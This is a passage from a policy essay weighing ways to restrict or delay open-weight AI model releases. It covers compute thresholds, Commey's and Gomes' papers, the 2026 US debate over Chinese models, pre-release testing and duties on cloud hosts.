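Compute is the simplest threshold because inspectors can check it against power and job records. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. By the rule of thumb for training compute, Kimi K3 would cross that line after 16 trillion training tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used. DeepSeek's V4-Pro uses fewer parameters for each token, so it would need 34 trillion. A ban above 10^25 FLOP might therefore cover Kimi K3 but not V4-Pro.

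It would also miss more models each year as algorithms improve, unless governments kept lowering the limit. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) adds that models small enough to run on ordinary computers may already fall below the Act's thresholds.

A threshold based on tested ability matches the danger more closely. OpenAI applied one when it decided whether to release gpt-oss. A joint ban could turn a private standard like this into law. Developers would then have a reason to report low scores, so governments would need to run the tests themselves. Plan A avoids much of this argument over thresholds by banning all new open releases of advanced models.

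A developer could also let someone "steal" its weights and deny responsibility. Penalties for any leak, whatever the cause, would discourage this and give companies a reason to improve their security. A ban that covered only the United States and China wouldn't stop Mistral, in France, from publishing a model above the line.

### What a six-month delay would gain

A slowdown could instead let companies publish any model, but no sooner than six months after they first offer it as a service. Defenders could use the service in the meantime to find and fix weaknesses. OpenAI once waited longer, taking 264 days between announcing the largest version of GPT-2 and publishing it. Moonshot waited only eleven days between opening Kimi K3 to users and publishing the weights, according to Commey. A six-month rule would have added 172 days, or 5.7 months, to Moonshot's wait.

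How much time defenders gain depends on which countries follow the rule. If only the United States did, Moonshot would still publish on day 11 and defenders would gain nothing. If only China did, an American developer might publish an equally good model first. Judging by Ergo's gap, that would happen around day 84, so defenders would gain about 73 days, or 2.4 months.

Those months are useful only if defenders finish their work in time. Commey gives a formula for the chance that they do:

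chance = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which well-resourced attackers find a substitute for the model, and τ is the delay in years. Commey's illustrative values are 0.95 for λ and 2.5 for μ, so protection takes 4.8 months on average. The last column of the table instead uses a μ of 0.5, so protection takes two years on average.

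| Who observes the delay | Equally good weights become public after | Gain for defenders | Chance of being ready, 4.8 months' work | Chance of being ready, two years' work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or only the US | 11 days | None | 7% | 1% |
| Only China | 84 days | 2.4 months | 40% | 10% |
| Both | 6 months | 5.7 months | 60% | 18% |

If protection takes two years, even an endless delay gives only a 34% chance, because attackers would often find another route first. The figures for a joint delay may be a little low, because a joint rule would also slow the attackers' search for substitutes.

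A fixed delay, however, would expire during a long slowdown. If both countries stopped training on the day the rule took effect, every model they had by then could be public six months later, with years of the pause remaining. Commey suggests tying early access for defenders to milestones such as tested patches and protected systems. Milestones would suit a pause better than a fixed date, but the governments would have to agree on when defenders had reached them.

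### Whether withholding delays the right people

Commey's *Who Does Withholding Delay?* also asks when a delay is worth having. It compares four ways to handle a finished model:

- keep it behind a controlled service
- give it to selected defenders first and publish it later
- publish it at once with safeguards
- publish it at once with minimal restrictions

Each policy's score is the benefit of access minus the harm from misuse, with later years counting for less. Publishing the weights also carries a one-off penalty because nobody can recall them. Harm rises more and more steeply as attackers pull ahead of defenders.

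The model assumes that skilled attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight AI, but that the safeguards still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and make the AI 13% less useful to defenders. It also assumes that each group either has an adequate substitute or has none, independently of whether the other groups have one.

With Commey's main values, publishing after a 1.72-year head start for defenders scores best, narrowly ahead of immediate release with safeguards. Controlled access comes third and minimal restrictions last. Commey then tries 2,048 combinations of values for 13 inputs. Immediate release with safeguards scores best in 43.6% of them, publishing after the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%.

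Withholding a model helps most when many amateurs would misuse it and skilled attackers have few other ways to get a similar one. In the quarter of the range with the most opportunistic misuse, controlled access wins 38.2% of the time, compared with 2.5% in the quarter with the least. Withholding can do harm when a hostile state already has an equally good model, because it deprives defenders of the model without hindering the state. An American company has even less reason to withhold a model when equally good Chinese weights are public, because amateurs can download those instead.

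Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is more concerned with where people go when a government restricts access. Most countries can't train a frontier model, and only 30 host public cloud regions with AI chips, so open weights are one of the few ways they can get AI they control. If governments restrict open weights without offering an alternative, Gomes expects people to turn to unapproved tools, foreign clouds and providers outside Western rules, where there is less oversight. The paper cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or had evidence that staff were using prohibited AI tools.

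Gomes would put the controls in the chips. New chips would log large training runs and check in regularly with a licensing authority, and the most capable models would run only as approved copies. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee this.

Both papers argue that restrictions often fail to stop capable actors while shutting out people with fewer options. But Gomes accepts that limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities, and controlled access does better than release in nearly a fifth of Commey's combinations.

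Commey's numbers are easy to criticize because they are all illustrative. Controlled access wins in 7.7% to 32.3% of combinations, depending on how widely the inputs vary. A one-off harm on the scale of a pandemic could outweigh everything else in the score. The assumption of independence also fits open weights badly, because when Moonshot publishes a model, attackers and defenders get it on the same day.

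Gomes' evidence is indirect. Smuggled chips and disobedient employees show that people evade restrictions, but not how many would get around a ban on new weights. Nobody can download a model that no one has published or leaked. The proposed chips are also hard to reconcile with the paper's defence of openness. If the most capable models may run only as approved copies, people can't freely run and modify them, so they would no longer be open in the usual sense.

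The two arguments are strongest against a restriction by one country. Neither is a strong objection to a rule that both the United States and China followed, because such a rule would remove the largest source of substitutes.

### The American dispute of 2026

Policymakers in Washington argued about one-sided restrictions through the summer of 2026. The government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had supported open models and left the decision to release one "fundamentally up to the developer", as quoted in Interconnects' *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*. Some officials already wanted a harder line on China. By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese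 firms* (Stan, 2026).

Kimi K3 revived the idea in July. Officials considered sanctions, a blacklist of Chinese makers of open models, and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with them, according to a New York Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. Officials also considered an executive order that would impose security requirements and liability on American companies that host Chinese models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling American models and illegally acquiring advanced Nvidia chips.

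Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is an open letter published on 24 July by 25 organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Hugging Face and Mistral. Google and OpenAI joined within days, and PPC Land counts 77 signatories. The letter admits that modified weights are hard to trace or reverse, but it opposes "premature restrictions" that would stifle competition or drive innovation overseas. It argues that closed models can also fail or be breached, and that a few large providers create single points of failure.

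Many of the signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to such models through their clouds. OpenAI's position was less clear. It signed the letter, but the New York Times reported that it had also lobbied privately for restrictions on Chinese models. Its spokesperson told Axios that Chinese progress was "not an argument against openness" and called for a national framework, without explaining how that would work.

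Anthropic was the only frontier company that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a statement on 27 July, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He instead asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

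The White House chose not to restrict open models. On 4 August it told companies that its new testing programme would not cover them, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The exemption also applies to American open models, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). By mid-October the government had not put the Chinese developers on the Entity List, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (2026).

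In November the administration issued rules to limit China's remote access to advanced American chips, the Associated Press reported. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the administration was also considering making American companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but had "stopped short of restricting" the developers. On 24 November a White House official told Reuters that the administration's policy was "strong support" for open weights.

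In late 2026, the American government was tightening controls on chips and letting developers decide whether to release weights. Chip controls may delay the next Chinese model, but they can't stop a company from releasing a model it has already trained.

A joint release rule would probably meet more resistance in Washington than the summer's proposals did, because it would also stop American releases. But the letter's warning about driving innovation overseas would apply less to it, since the strongest overseas developers would be under the same rule. China would also give something up. Commey notes that its government promotes open-source communities abroad, especially in the Global South, and the rule would limit what those communities could get from Chinese companies.

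### Testing before release

Mandatory testing is the only one of Amodei's three measures that could become a joint rule for releases. He writes that it would have to be global and include China to work. He thinks this may be possible for biological weapons, because China also has an interest in preventing them.

The American programme is far from this. Developers submit models voluntarily, and only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities are supposed to qualify. The government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before release. If a 30-day wait had started at Kimi K3's launch, its weights would have come out 19 days later than they did.

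Exempting open models gets safety priorities backwards, because tests done after the weights are released can only warn people. Xinhua reports that exempt models might face review later if their abilities increase sharply, but that review could also come too late.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross has argued that regulation would strangle innovation and be obsolete within 48 hours. Tests do go out of date quickly, so the passing threshold would have to leave a margin for later improvement. The two governments would also have to agree on which results rule out a release, or a developer could fail the test and publish the model anyway.

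Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent regulator modelled on the body that American brokers fund and run to regulate themselves. AI companies would have a significant say over safety reviews. Such a regulator might work faster than a government agency, but China would have little reason to trust its verdicts on American models, so a joint rule would probably need government testers from both countries.

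### Hosting platforms as a point of control

Most people who use the largest open models rent them from someone else. According to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Airbnb says it runs Chinese models only through approved US-based providers. In *Has the AI race shifted*, Shao and Graylin (2026) point out that Chinese developers have also relied on overseas clouds to run much of their models' workload.

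Many users therefore reach the largest open models through cloud companies. These companies can do much of what the developer of a closed model does, such as checking who their customers are, filtering requests, keeping logs and closing accounts. A hosting rule would also cover models that are already public, unlike a release ban, a delay or a pre-release test.

The American government can act quickly on hosted models. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to its two newest models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time. One of them, Fable 5, came back on 1 July. A similar order to American clouds could end most commercial rental of Kimi K3 in the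 United States within days.

It wouldn't reach a host in another country or a company with its own servers. The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* quotes Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, warning that scaring large clouds away from Chinese models would drive start-ups to "sketchier providers". Gomes' displacement argument is strongest here, because customers can switch hosts in an afternoon and keep the same model.

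Duties on hosts would therefore work better than a ban on hosting. If a large cloud may offer Kimi K3 but has to screen its customers and log suspicious requests, most businesses have little reason to leave. Liability could reinforce these duties. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive holds companies liable for defects in software they supply commercially, and Gomes argues that this covers cloud providers and firms that sell fine-tuning. The directive exempts free software supplied outside a business, so it would not cover a hobbyist who posts an uncensored model.

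Repositories are harder to regulate in this way. They could remove models advertised as uncensored, but checking the identity of everyone who downloads a file would end open access. Just Security makes this argument about export controls.

### Open release with spending on defence

Under the last option, developers remain free to publish, and money goes to protecting people from the results. The open letter supports this approach, partly on the grounds that more people looking for flaws will find more of them. A government can do this without anyone else's agreement.

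The United States took a step toward securing software on 14 July 2026, when the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects flaws found with AI help, checks and ranks them, and passes them to the people who defend government systems and critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the announcement gives no figures on how quickly anyone fixes the flaws. Attackers can still target a hospital or a small supplier that hasn't installed the latest patch.

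Biology is the harder case. Amodei disagrees with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take several years at best. He offers this as a worry for testers to check, since nobody has shown it. If he is right, a government that relied on defence alone would have to start years before public models could give such help, and it might not know when they will be able to.
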